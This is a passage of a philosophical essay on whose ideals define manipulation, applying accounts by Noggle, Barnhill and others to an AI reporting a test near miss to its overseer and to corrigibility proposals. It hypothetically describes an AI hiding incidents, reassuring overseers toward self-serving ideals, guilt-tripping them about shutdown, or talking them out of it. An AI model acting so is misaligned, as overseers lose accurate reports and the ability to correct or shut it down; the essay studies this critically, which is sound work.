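The draft's definition refers to "(the manipulator's) ideals". The definition in Barnhill's published chapter, "What Is Manipulation?" (2014), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refers only to "ideals for belief, desire, or emotion". According to the encyclopedia, Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the influencer's standard and sometimes by an objective one. Maria, who appears in the chapter but not in the draft, may be part of the reason for the change, since the draft's wording implies that she couldn't manipulate anyone.

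The quoted sentence also omits the draft's word "intentionally". The omission is weak evidence that Barnhill now counts accidental influence as manipulation, because Werner cites the chapter as an example of an account that combines some kind of guilty mind with other criteria. He also interprets the chapter as amending the manipulator-ideals reading by adding the target's objective self-interest.

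In a footnote to her draft, Barnhill says she found some of Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches manipulative because they inspired more hope than their content warranted. Most of her friends thought the hope was appropriate, and some thought it was unwarranted but saw nothing wrong with that. None of these opinions depends on how hopeful Obama thought his audience should be. Yet people also accept "he really believed it" as a defence against the charge, so the suggestion that people use "manipulative" inconsistently is plausible.

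If it is right, counterexamples can't establish which reading is correct. Someone who calls the sincere racist candidate a manipulator and someone who denies it may both be using the word properly. But if a definition doesn't specify whose ideals count, we can't use it to decide whether the candidate is a manipulator until someone supplies a standard.

### One standard for blame and another for policy

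Noggle has proposed using different standards for different purposes. Werner reports that in a 2018 paper on nudges, Noggle keeps the manipulator's ideals as the standard for deciding whether someone is guilty of acting manipulatively. He suggests that objective criteria might be better for policy questions, such as whether to let health professionals use nudges.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a case that raises both kinds of question. Dr. Rasmussin's patient, Ms. Jackson, is ninety years old and probably has no more than six months to live. She demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, because a younger or healthier patient would benefit more. To avoid hurting her feelings, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment rather than that 90% survive,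 and she decides against it.

Noggle would judge Dr. Rasmussin by asking whether he thought the wording deserved to affect Ms. Jackson's decision. Presumably he didn't, so on Noggle's account he manipulated her. A hospital setting a rule for all its doctors can't investigate what each of them privately considers relevant, so it would ask whether the wording makes patients decide worse. It then needs a view of what counts as deciding worse. Ms. Jackson thinks that nothing that might extend her life is futile, and her doctor disagrees. An objective criterion has to either settle that dispute or apply only to how she reached her decision.

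Werner objects that nothing connects the two uses of the concept. A hospital could ban a practice as manipulative even if none of the doctors who use it acts manipulatively. He adds that blame would remain precarious, because each person would still be judged by a standard that comes only from her. The first objection has a partial answer. Once a hospital has found that a wording distorts decisions and has told its staff, a doctor can hardly go on thinking that the wording is harmless. Policy findings can therefore affect what individuals are guilty of, but only if they accept the findings, and the racist principal would ignore an official report on how to treat students.

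### Whose mistake it is on the Mistake Account

Noggle's later theory doesn't mention ideals. His *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) defines manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Noggle also wrote, summarizes the version in his 2025 book. That version recognizes two kinds of mistake, and links faulty mental states to manipulative trickery and akratic choices to manipulative pressure.

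For akratic choices, the target's own judgement sets the standard. A student who thinks he should stay home and study, but lets his friends tempt him to a party, acts akratically regardless of whether the party does him good or what his friends think of studying. For faulty mental states, neither the 2020 definition nor the encyclopedia entry's summary specifies whose standard applies. The entry sorts several other accounts by whether they use the influencer's standard or an objective one, but doesn't put the Mistake Account in either group. It mentions that Noggle thinks the theory can also be stated in terms of tracking reasons, but that version leaves open which reasons count.

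The word "mistake" suggests an objective standard. Suppose a chess player talks his opponent into a move that he believes is a blunder, but it turns out to be the winning move. He tried to get her to make a mistake, but she didn't make one. On the 2020 definition, he was manipulating her, because the attempt is enough. The encyclopedia describes the later theory as one on which manipulation "operates by inducing a mistake", and on that wording he seems to have failed to manipulate her. So even when the standard for mistakes is objective, the manipulator's beliefs matter more if an attempt is enough for manipulation than if the attempt has to succeed.

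### Werner's five conditions

Werner pays less attention to who owns the ideal than to how the influencer arrives at her view of it. He thinks that someone who really cares about another person's ideal condition must try to reconstruct it rationally. The requirements that Egon would fail come from a list of five, on which she should

- take into account how the other person's situation and interests differ from her own, and how each of them interprets these,
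- recognize that people disagree about which attitudes are ideal,
- be aware of her own limitations and vulnerabilities and of his,
- be willing to discuss his reasons with him openly, with the goal of mutual understanding, and
- respect areas of life in which people express themselves or commit themselves without relying on reasons, including existential choices.

For Mike, this would mean noticing that Janice's finances and wishes aren't his, that people disagree about what daughters owe their parents, and that he may worry too much about money. He would have to discuss the trip with her and accept that she might want to see Brazil for no further reason. The fifth condition would also protect the nun's vow of obedience from an influencer who thinks every commitment needs an argument.

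The conditions give good results in some of the earlier cases. The widower and his sister, who have thought about grief together for years, could meet all of them even if they are wrong about grief. The racist principal meets almost none. But the conditions don't settle cases where a conscientious influencer still disagrees with the target. After a long and fair discussion, Mike may still believe that Janice should feel terrible about going. If he then makes her feel terrible by sighing at every meal, he is moving her toward an ideal that he reached responsibly. The fourth condition counts against the sighing, but because of how he treats her, not because of how guilty she ends up feeling.

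Werner, who calls his list sketchy and incomplete, similarly concludes that an ideal-deviation account has to derive rules for how two people may treat each other from norms for only one person's state of mind. Some other accounts state such rules directly. On Klenk's account, for example, manipulators are careless about whether they reveal reasons to people.

### Manipulators who give good reasons

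If the way people treat each other matters in its own right, someone might be able to manipulate a person whose beliefs, desires and emotions all remain as they should be. Gorin argues that this happens. In a case called Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure she will believe it, he spends the time giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her throughout, although what he told her was true and useful. Gorin adds that she had good reason to trust the man, because he never told the lie that would have made her trust unwise.

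Noggle can answer that the man expected her to keep trusting him after he had stopped deserving it, so by his own standard he was trying to make her too trusting. She also had a false belief about why he was so helpful, which falls short of the ideal for beliefs on any of the three readings. Radim Belohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019) argues that Noggle's theory can survive Gorin's challenge and that manipulation essentially involves deceiving people about the manipulator's intentions. This second claim would explain the verdict on Trust Me.

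In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. On everything except emissions, she adopts the most popular positions and argues for them well. After winning, she aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so people who vote for her because of her platform have good reasons. But they pay too little attention to her emissions policy. They would consider it relevant, and so does she, since it is her only motive for running. All three readings can therefore count Green as a manipulator. If she had told voters that she was adopting popular positions so that she could cut emissions, it isn't clear that she would have been manipulating them.

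Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator thinks the target has good reason to do what she is getting him to do. This objection is weaker, because Noggle's account assesses beliefs, desires and emotions rather than the resulting behaviour. The nurse thinks her patient should take his medicine, but she doesn't think her flirting is a good reason to take it.

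A more difficult case involves Jacques, who believes that life would be meaningless without God and that a meaningless life isn't worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, intending him to kill himself. After some reflection, Jacques does. If James is himself an atheist, he has moved Jacques's belief about God toward what he considers the truth. Jacques's desire to die also fits Jacques's own view of his reasons, which is all that Noggle's ideal for desires requires. On the target-ideals reading, nothing seems to be wrong either, at least if Jacques wants to follow the arguments wherever they lead. The objective reading gives grounds to criticize James if life is worth living without God, but Jacques was already mistaken about that, and James exploited the mistake. Gorin suggests that an account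 like Claudia Mills's, on which manipulators knowingly disguise bad reasons as good ones, would have to be amended to cover this kind of exploitation, and an ideal-deviation account needs a similar amendment. Another possibility is that James is guilty of something worse than manipulation, and that calling it manipulation adds little.

Gorin also imagines a doctor who uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that agrees with her own considered judgement but that her depression makes hard to reach. Gorin calls this manipulation, though he doesn't think it is wrong. The doctor and the patient can both regard the decision as ideal, and it may actually be the best one. Noggle would probably call this counselling by non-rational means, unless the doctor has made her give too much weight to the wording. Either description seems defensible, and asking whose ideals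 apply doesn't settle which is right.

### Pressure that leaves nothing to correct

Open pressure is a more serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve trickery, and it isn't clear that they give the target any faulty mental state. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants, so deception about intentions can't explain these cases.

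Suppose Mike tells Janice that he will sulk for a month if she goes to Brazil. She knows he means it, decides that a month of sulking would be worse than missing the trip, and cancels. Hansel's sulking made his disappointment weigh more than it should have, but Janice weighs Mike's sulking correctly. Her belief is true, her annoyance is proportionate, and her desire to cancel fits her reasons. Mike, Janice and an impartial observer could all agree about this, so Mike hasn't increased the distance from the ideal on any of the first section's three readings. Yet many people would call what he did manipulation. The encyclopedia describes a similar example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but he takes it for the sake of their relationship.

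Noggle replies in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically. This fits some cases well. Barnhill discusses one from Joel Rudinow, in which Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife starts to seduce him. He protests that he doesn't want to be tempted and accuses her of trying to keep him at home, which she immediately admits. Neither is deceived, but if he stays, he acts against his own judgement. The same is true of a father who thinks his daughter shouldn't have an ice cream and gives in the tenth time she asks.

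The claim about akrasia doesn't fit Janice, who made a sensible choice in a situation that Mike had made worse, or a father who calmly decides that buying an ice cream is better than another hour of nagging. Noggle could say that these people give in to pressure without being manipulated. But then two children who nag in exactly the same way may differ in whether they manipulate their fathers, depending on a detail of the fathers' reasoning that neither child knows or cares about. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether the claim is convincing.

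Janice's case may instead belong with what Noggle, in his article on politics, calls situational manipulation. In an example he takes from Rudinow, a man called Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene, and the police bring him back and recommend keeping him overnight. Smith manipulates the police by making them believe that he is suicidal. He manipulates the officer by changing the situation so that the officer has no acceptable alternative to admitting him, though the officer may be responding just as he should.

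Barnhill makes a similar distinction. In one of her cases, a couple are discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. That partner calls out to ask the children whether they would like to go, and they cheer. The other partner agrees rather than disappoint them, which is now the ideal response. Barnhill calls this manipulating a situation, as distinct from manipulating a person, and admits that she has no account that covers both. So an ideal-deviation account, whichever ideals it uses, seems to explain only some of what people call manipulation, because someone can respond well to a change that another person has made in their options, without departing from an ideal.

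### Cohen's cluster concept

These difficulties might mean that manipulation has no definition. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that many features, including deceptiveness, pressure and ulterior motives, help make an influence manipulative, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting and jokes that she will adopt it once her readers produce seventeen counterexamples to her own account.

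Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, says that we still lack a broad philosophical theory of the subject. The theory he goes on to develop, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, treats manipulation as a cluster concept. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear examples, and there is no sharp boundary. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor of operating someone like a mechanism, which Cohen calls "mechanification". The metaphor fits better the more an influence has certain features:

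- The influencer intends to influence the target in this mechanical way.
- She gets into the target's head.
- She exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities.
- The influence isn't transparent.
- It has effects that the target doesn't want.
- It departs from what we would expect in the situation.

Of Cohen's features, intention depends on the manipulator's point of view, and whether an effect is unwanted depends on the target's. Calling something a vulnerability usually involves a judgement about how people should function, which may be objective. If Cohen is right, each of the three readings presents part of the concept as the whole. We can also judge how closely a case resembles the clear cases of manipulation without deciding whose ideals set the standard. The racist principal resembles them because he intends to control his student and exploits her insecurity, even though he believes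 that his influence is good for her. The health visitor's frightening stories also resemble them in some ways, but she is a less clear example because she doesn't intend to mislead the parents.

The cluster view is hard to refute with counterexamples, since a defender can say that any surprising case has some of the features and lacks others. For the same reason, the view is less informative about disputed cases. Cohen draws the boundaries so widely that manipulation includes harmless ways of easing social awkwardness, and he concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. The encyclopedia's reply is that people who call an influence manipulative usually mean to criticize it. A philosopher could accept that the ordinary concept is a cluster and still define a narrower one for a particular purpose.

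According to the encyclopedia, Barnhill has more recently suggested that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the charge and asking whether that feature is objectionable. In the principal's case, the feature is his attempt to stop a student from thinking. People can agree that this is wrong while disagreeing about whether to call it manipulation, but anyone who writes a rule against manipulation still has to decide which features the rule prohibits.

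## What an AI must know about its overseers to apply each standard

An AI can follow a rule against manipulating its overseers (the people with authority to instruct, correct or shut it down) only if it can tell what the rule prohibits. Noggle worries that influencers often don't know the target's ideals, and an AI may know less about its overseer than her colleagues do. How much this matters depends on whose ideals set the standard and on whether the AI is influencing the overseer's beliefs, desires or emotions.

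On any reading, the AI has to estimate what the overseer's state of mind would be if the AI did nothing (*s*₀ in the first section's formula) and what it would be if the AI acted (*s*₁). The table below lists only what the AI needs to know to find the ideal. Belief has two rows because Noggle sets separate norms for truth and relevance.

| Lever | Manipulator-ideals reading | Target-ideals reading | Objective-ideals reading |
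|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: truth | What the AI itself takes to be true | What is true, assuming she wants true beliefs | What is true |
| Belief: relevance | What she is deciding, and what the AI thinks matters to it | What she thinks matters to the decision | What really matters to the decision |
| Desire | What she believes she has most reason to do | What she thinks she should want | What she believes she has most reason to do, or what she really has most reason to do |
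| Emotion | What she wants and believes, and how strong a feeling the AI thinks this warrants | How strong a feeling she thinks appropriate | What she wants, whether her beliefs are true, and how strong a feeling is really fitting |

The first column of the table shows what Noggle's norms would require of an AI that accepted them. The table isn't his, and he doesn't draw this inference himself.

Truth is the easiest case. An AI can check whether a statement about a test result is true without knowing anything about the overseer's values. On the target-ideals reading, the AI also has to assume that the overseer wants true beliefs, but this is safe to assume of almost anyone who supervises an AI.

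Relevance depends on values, because a fact is relevant to a decision only if it bears on something that matters in that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate nutrition labels might subtly lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. Whether the labels direct attention to the right thing depends on what matters in a meal. Similarly, an overseer who is grading answers blind doesn't want to know which model wrote them, even though the information would be true. A review usually has a stated purpose, which narrows what counts as relevant, but the AI may not be able to tell from that purpose how much a small risk should count against a month's delay.

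Noggle's norm for desires refers to the person's own beliefs about her reasons. Suppose an AI makes an overseer keener to finish a safety review she has been putting off. If she believes she should finish it, the AI has helped her resist temptation, but if she believes her time is better spent on another system, the AI has tempted her. His norm for emotions refers to both her beliefs and her desires. Noggle says that hope and joy suit someone who believes that what she wants is true or likely, while fear and anger suit someone who believes it is false or unlikely. The AI therefore can't tell whether an overseer should be worried about a launch without knowing what she wants from it.

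So even the manipulator-ideals reading requires some knowledge of the overseer, which weakens Noggle's argument from ignorance. An AI might be sure of a general norm, such as that an overseer's desires should follow her judgement, without knowing what it requires in her case. Noggle could reply that the AI can go by its best guess, since an honest mistake about her wouldn't make it a manipulator. That seems right, but then the AI has to guess about her mind on both the manipulator-ideals and target-ideals readings. It could avoid this only if its ideals for her didn't depend on what she wants and believes, and such ideals would probably be bad.

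### A worked example

Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to deploy a system, and her concern about it is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI knows about an incident in testing that almost caused harm. It expects a true report of the incident to raise her concern to 0.6, which it thinks is the right level for her. Her own ideal is either 0.3 or 0.7, and as far as the AI knows, these are equally likely. The actual ideal level is 0.45.

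| Standard | Ideal | Distance without the report | Distance with the report | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ideal | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | Passes |
| The overseer's ideal, if 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | Fails |
| The overseer's ideal, if 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | Passes |
| The objective ideal | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 | Fails |

The report passes under the AI's ideal, fails under the objective one, and is equally likely to pass or fail under the overseer's.

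Averaging over her possible ideals doesn't help if the AI considers them equally likely, because the expected change is then zero. If the AI instead gave 0.7 a probability of *p*, the expected change would be 0.2 × (1 − 2*p*), and the report would pass on average whenever *p* was above one half. An AI that assumes she would agree with it will consider 0.7 more likely, since that is closer to its own ideal of 0.6, and will conclude that the report passes.

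The AI doesn't need to know her exact ideal, though. Raising her concern from 0.4 to 0.6 brings her closer to any ideal above the midpoint, 0.5, and takes her further from any ideal below it. So it may be enough for the AI to know that she would rather worry too much than too little.

The AI can only estimate the objective ideal by using its own judgement. An AI told to use the objective standard will therefore use 0.6 and conclude that the report passes, just as it does by its own ideals. The two standards differ in practice only if someone else checks the result.

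True statements can be used to manipulate people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells him about recent crashes that really happened. It may still seem strange to call a true and relevant report manipulative, and Hanna's definition avoids doing so because it covers only non-rational means. The AI could also add context to its report, such as how many tests went smoothly. If her concern then rose only to 0.45, the report would pass under both the AI's ideal and the objective one, but it would still fail under her own ideal if that were 0.3.

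### Testing every candidate ideal

A cautious AI could follow the rule of influencing its overseer only when this wouldn't take her further from any ideal she might have. This rule prohibits both the report, which fails if her ideal is 0.3, and reassuring her, which fails if her ideal is 0.7. Her current concern lies between the two candidates, so any change would take her further from at least one. The rule is less restrictive when the candidates are on the same side of her current concern. If her ideal were either 0.55 or 0.7, the AI could raise her concern to anything up to 0.7.

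Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a formal rule of this kind. They model a person's values as a reward function, which assigns numbers to what happens, and they allow the AI's actions to change this function. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

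*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, θ is one of the person's possible states of mind, and *EU*_θ is expected value under the reward function for that state of mind. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now, but if it happened, he would want the AI to keep showing them. The only policy that satisfies the rule in this case is to do nothing.

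The rule in the near-miss example covers ideals the overseer might have now, while their rule covers values a person might later acquire. Their rule therefore gives a veto to the conspiracy theorist Bob could become, even though he would have those values only because of the AI. An AI that is uncertain about its overseer's present values could exclude any that only its own influence would produce, but in the near-miss example both 0.3 and 0.7 would remain. It could also ignore improbable candidates, but then it would rely on its own view of what overseers are likely to value.

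Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI that can change people's values, including one based on this rule. They find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. They remain somewhat optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose values should count. But someone helping a friend can often see how she reacts and change course. This may be harder for an AI that sends its overseer one report before an important decision.

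### Staying silent

Under Noggle's relevance norm, an AI manipulates its overseer if it thinks the near miss is relevant and hides it to keep her calm, just as the charity manipulates donors by keeping quiet about its overhead. This is true even if being calm brings her closer to her own ideal. The AI can't solve this by telling her everything, because the same norm rules out flooding her with irrelevant facts.

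The formula gives a different answer because it compares an act with not acting. If silence counts as not acting, it changes nothing and passes on every reading. But if the AI's job includes reporting incidents, the overseer's concern would normally rise to 0.6, and silence would keep it at 0.4. Compared with reporting, silence takes her 0.2 further from the AI's ideal, and also 0.2 further from her own if that is 0.7. The rule that tests every candidate permits the report and prohibits silence if reporting is the default, and does the reverse if silence is the default. So before anyone can apply the rule, someone has to decide what the AI should normally tell its overseer, which people can do without knowing how worried she wants to be.

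Marcia Baron's account of manipulativeness also counts against treating silence as the safe option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others. The opposite vice is failing to give helpful advice or to stop a drunk guest from driving home. An AI that never risked influencing its overseer would have this vice, and the overseer would have to decide without information that only the AI had.

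### Asking the overseer

The AI could ask the overseer what she considers ideal. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a social media platform could similarly ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and take their answers into account in its recommendations. It could also ask them later whether they approve of how they have changed. The researchers point out that some of the users' wishes may conflict with the platform's interests, and that some may be unethical to respect.

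Asking also influences people. If the AI asks how worried the overseer would want to be about a near miss, she will probably guess that there has been one. The wording matters, since "a near miss" sounds worse than "an irregularity". Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether an AI has changed their behaviour may make them more likely to say yes, because people tend to agree with what a question suggests. To know whether a question will move the overseer away from her ideal, the AI would already need to know the ideal it is asking about. The problem is limited, though, because a brief, neutral question will usually affect her much less than the report would.

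It helps if the AI asks the overseer, before any incidents occur, which kinds to report and how much context to include. With her answer, it could report the near miss without knowing whether her ideal is 0.3 or 0.7, and her instructions wouldn't depend on how it described this particular incident. She can't foresee every kind of incident, but her instructions would cover many.

Asking only after the fact is riskier, because an AI that needs the overseer's approval at the end could get it by changing her until she approves. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that judging influence only by the person's final values gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. Bob, for example, would approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* raises a related worry about AI motivations that depend on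 human desires, since an AI can manipulate those desires. Its author is still looking for a definition of manipulation that an AI couldn't exploit.

### Judging beliefs alone

The AI could avoid many of these problems if the rule applied only to beliefs. It could then report the near miss as long as this didn't give the overseer false beliefs, and it wouldn't need to know how worried she should be. The rule should cover all the beliefs she forms, not just the AI's statements. If the AI tells her about three near misses without mentioning ten thousand uneventful tests, every sentence may be true, but she may come to believe that near misses are common.

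But someone can frighten people without giving them false beliefs. A traveller may know that flying is very safe and still be too scared to board after someone tells him about several crashes. A rule based only on whether his beliefs were true would permit this. Adding Noggle's relevance norm would help, but then the AI would again need to know what matters to the decision. Even then, the rule would permit an AI to make its overseer feel guilty about shutting it down, as long as it said nothing false or irrelevant.

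### What an intention requirement changes

In the near-miss example, the AI doesn't know whether the report will move the overseer closer to her ideal or further from it. If manipulation requires the AI to believe it is leading her away from her ideal, then the AI isn't manipulating her. That is sensible for an honest report, but it also makes ignorance an excuse. The same report could become manipulative if the AI learned that her ideal was almost certainly 0.3, so an AI that wanted to remain free to send such reports would have a reason to avoid learning what her ideal is.

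One response is to say that an AI can manipulate the overseer without believing that its influence leads her astray. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite Baron's view that a manipulator need only be trying to achieve something and be reckless about how. Similarly, Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* argues that manipulation is careless influence. An AI wouldn't be careless in this sense if it reported the near miss because the incident gave the overseer a reason to reconsider. It would be careless if it chose the incident only because frightened overseers tend to say no, without considering whether the incident gave her a reason to do so. This distinction doesn't depend on whether her ideal is 0.3 or 0.7, but the AI would still have to judge what counts as a reason in her decision.

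It also matters whether the AI intends the overseer to become more worried or merely expects it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents an account on which intention is "choice with commitment" and agents need not intend every side effect they expect. On that account, an AI that reports the incident to inform her doesn't necessarily intend to worry her.

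*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues that turns this distinction into a test. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if some alternative policy would have served the agent just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the overseer's concern were certain to rise to 0.6 whether or not the AI reported the incident. If the AI wanted only to delay the deployment by worrying her, it would no longer need to report, so by this test it intends to worry her. If it wanted her to know what happened, it would still have a reason to report, and her concern is a side effect. The test shows whether the AI is aiming at her concern, but not whether it thinks that much concern is bad for her, which still matters on Noggle's account.

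### Whether AI systems have intentions

The test only works if there is some fact about what the AI is trying to do. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to define intention without claiming that AI systems have minds like ours. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss more precise criteria. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner say, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own world model and utility function. Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, instead defines what it means to intend a result. The system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it.

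Such criteria are hard to apply to language models, which have no explicit utility function or world model that researchers can inspect. The paper concluded that there was no consensus on how to measure intention, but that leaving it out of the definition would also cause problems. For example, a system that is still learning may try actions at random and happen to do something harmful and covert that benefits it. The authors thought calling this manipulation would be too lax, since the system doesn't do it consistently.

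Later work hasn't resolved the problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can often guess what an animal wants, because animals need to eat, fight, flee and mate, but we are much less sure what language models want, if anything. It is also hard to tell what they believe. A model may contradict itself, and if it only produces text, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises researchers to be careful about calling a model deceptive unless they can show that it represents the truth while saying something false.

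Some recent evaluations use a model's written reasoning as evidence of its plans. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversations, has a category for cases where a user points out an error and the model plans in its reasoning not to compromise, then refuses in its reply to admit that its position has limitations. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but it may omit or misdescribe what produced the reply. Other work still defines manipulation in terms of intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, defines harmful manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or undermining people's capacity to reason.

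It can also be unclear what a model knows about the person it is talking to. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six language models. The classifier could detect what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, even when the message didn't say so, but three of the six models failed to act on this information. The experiment tested for one particular intent, not for anyone's ideals, but a model might similarly represent how worried its overseer wants to be and not use that information when it writes a report. It isn't obvious whether such a model knows that it is leading her away from her ideal, and so whether it meets an intention requirement.

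We could instead ask what function an influence serves. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a view on which manipulation can't be accidental but need not be intentional. For example, a website's design can have the function of influencing visitors even if nobody intended it to. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* adds that without an intention requirement, we can call an algorithm itself the manipulator and expect companies to take precautions before releasing it. Asking about function seems more practical for AI than trying to discover hidden intentions. But a function isn't an ideal, so someone still has to say what makes the influence bad for the person affected.

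### An AI with self-serving ideals

On the manipulator-ideals reading, the AI needs to know the least about other people's standards, but the verdict depends entirely on its own. Suppose it thinks the overseer's concern should be only 0.1, and it reassures her with true statements until her concern falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Her distance from the AI's ideal falls from 0.3 to zero, so on this reading the AI hasn't manipulated her. But her distance from the objective ideal rises from 0.05 to 0.35, and she is also further from her own ideal, whether that is 0.3 or 0.7.

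Like Werner's Egon, the AI may think overseers are in an ideal state when they don't get in its way. But its ideals for them could have the same effect without being selfish. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that training a language model on people's ratings of its answers may teach it to win approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A model trained this way might come to treat a satisfied overseer as a well-informed one, and it would then reassure her for what it took to be her own good.

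This kind of influence would also be hard to detect. If the AI concludes in its written reasoning that the overseer is too worried and that it should reassure her, and then reassures her, comparing its reasoning with its reply won't reveal any insincerity. If she asks whether it is manipulating her, it can truthfully say that, by its own standard, it isn't.

The AI's mistaken ideal can also make honesty count as manipulation. If the AI reports the near miss and her concern rises to 0.6, her concern will be 0.5 away from the level the AI thinks is ideal, up from 0.3, so the report is manipulative by the AI's own standard. If the AI also thinks the incident is too minor to be relevant, its standard permits silence, and a rule against manipulation would then require it to hide the near miss from its overseer.

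## The standards used in proposals and rules for AI under human oversight

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down and doesn't improperly influence their decision whether to do so. An AI could avoid a shutdown by disabling the switch or by talking the overseer out of pressing it. Forbidding that kind of persuasion without banning all conversation requires a standard of proper influence. People who propose ways to make AI corrigible seldom say whose ideals supply that standard, though readers can usually tell from their definitions and examples.

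### Armstrong's idealised outcome

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) describes an ageing billionaire who is writing his will. He asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews, but he won't have time to look through them all. The valet could tilt the decision by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, which Armstrong calls clearly manipulative. It would be better to ask the billionaire what criteria he wants to use and then pick a representative set of photos relevant to them.

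Armstrong then considers harder versions of the case. In one, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. In another, he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he misremembers what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was. All three are versions of the target's ideals, and they may favour different grandnephews. In a third, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. Whatever the valet chooses to teach him will shape the values he later uses to judge the result.

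Armstrong thinks an AI could learn to avoid a list of forbidden methods, such as threats, tricks, emotional abuse and slanted information, but that such a list wouldn't prevent improper influence. An AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation wouldn't need those methods. He concludes that improper influence has to be judged by its outcome, comparing what the person has been led to do, believe or value with an idealised version of that outcome. The AI then has to work out people's true values, and Armstrong asks why, once it has done so, it shouldn't simply pursue those values directly.

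This standard could be an idealised version of the target's ideals or an objective one, because "true" values could mean those the billionaire would endorse after reflection or those he ought to have. Armstrong describes human values as "underdefined, contradictory, and manipulable", which suggests the first reading, but he doesn't say how to idealise them.

*The limits of corrigibility* includes two caveats. The AI might only have to find a range of acceptable outcomes and stay within it. It might also know that a person should value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what the safe contains. It would then know how the person's values depend on a piece of evidence, but not what those values finally are. Armstrong thinks the AI still has to do almost all the work of establishing human values in these cases.

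Armstrong's view seems too pessimistic about the photo albums. Noggle's norm of relevance is enough to show that the order of the photos shouldn't decide how the money is divided, even if nobody knows the right division or the range of acceptable ones. The charity case supports Armstrong much better, because the acceptable range would include many charities that have little in common, and the valet's choice of what to emphasise would pick one of them. So the caveat helps least when the target's values are unsettled, which is also when influence matters most.

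Armstrong thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful as intermediate steps, for instance in an AI that is indifferent to some of its effects on people. He says such techniques can at best turn the AI's manipulation of a person from a goal-directed process into a random walk. The first section's formula refers to the state the manipulator intends to bring about, so by that formula an AI with no preferred outcome isn't manipulating anyone, though the person may still end up far from any ideal.

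### Christiano's question to the AI

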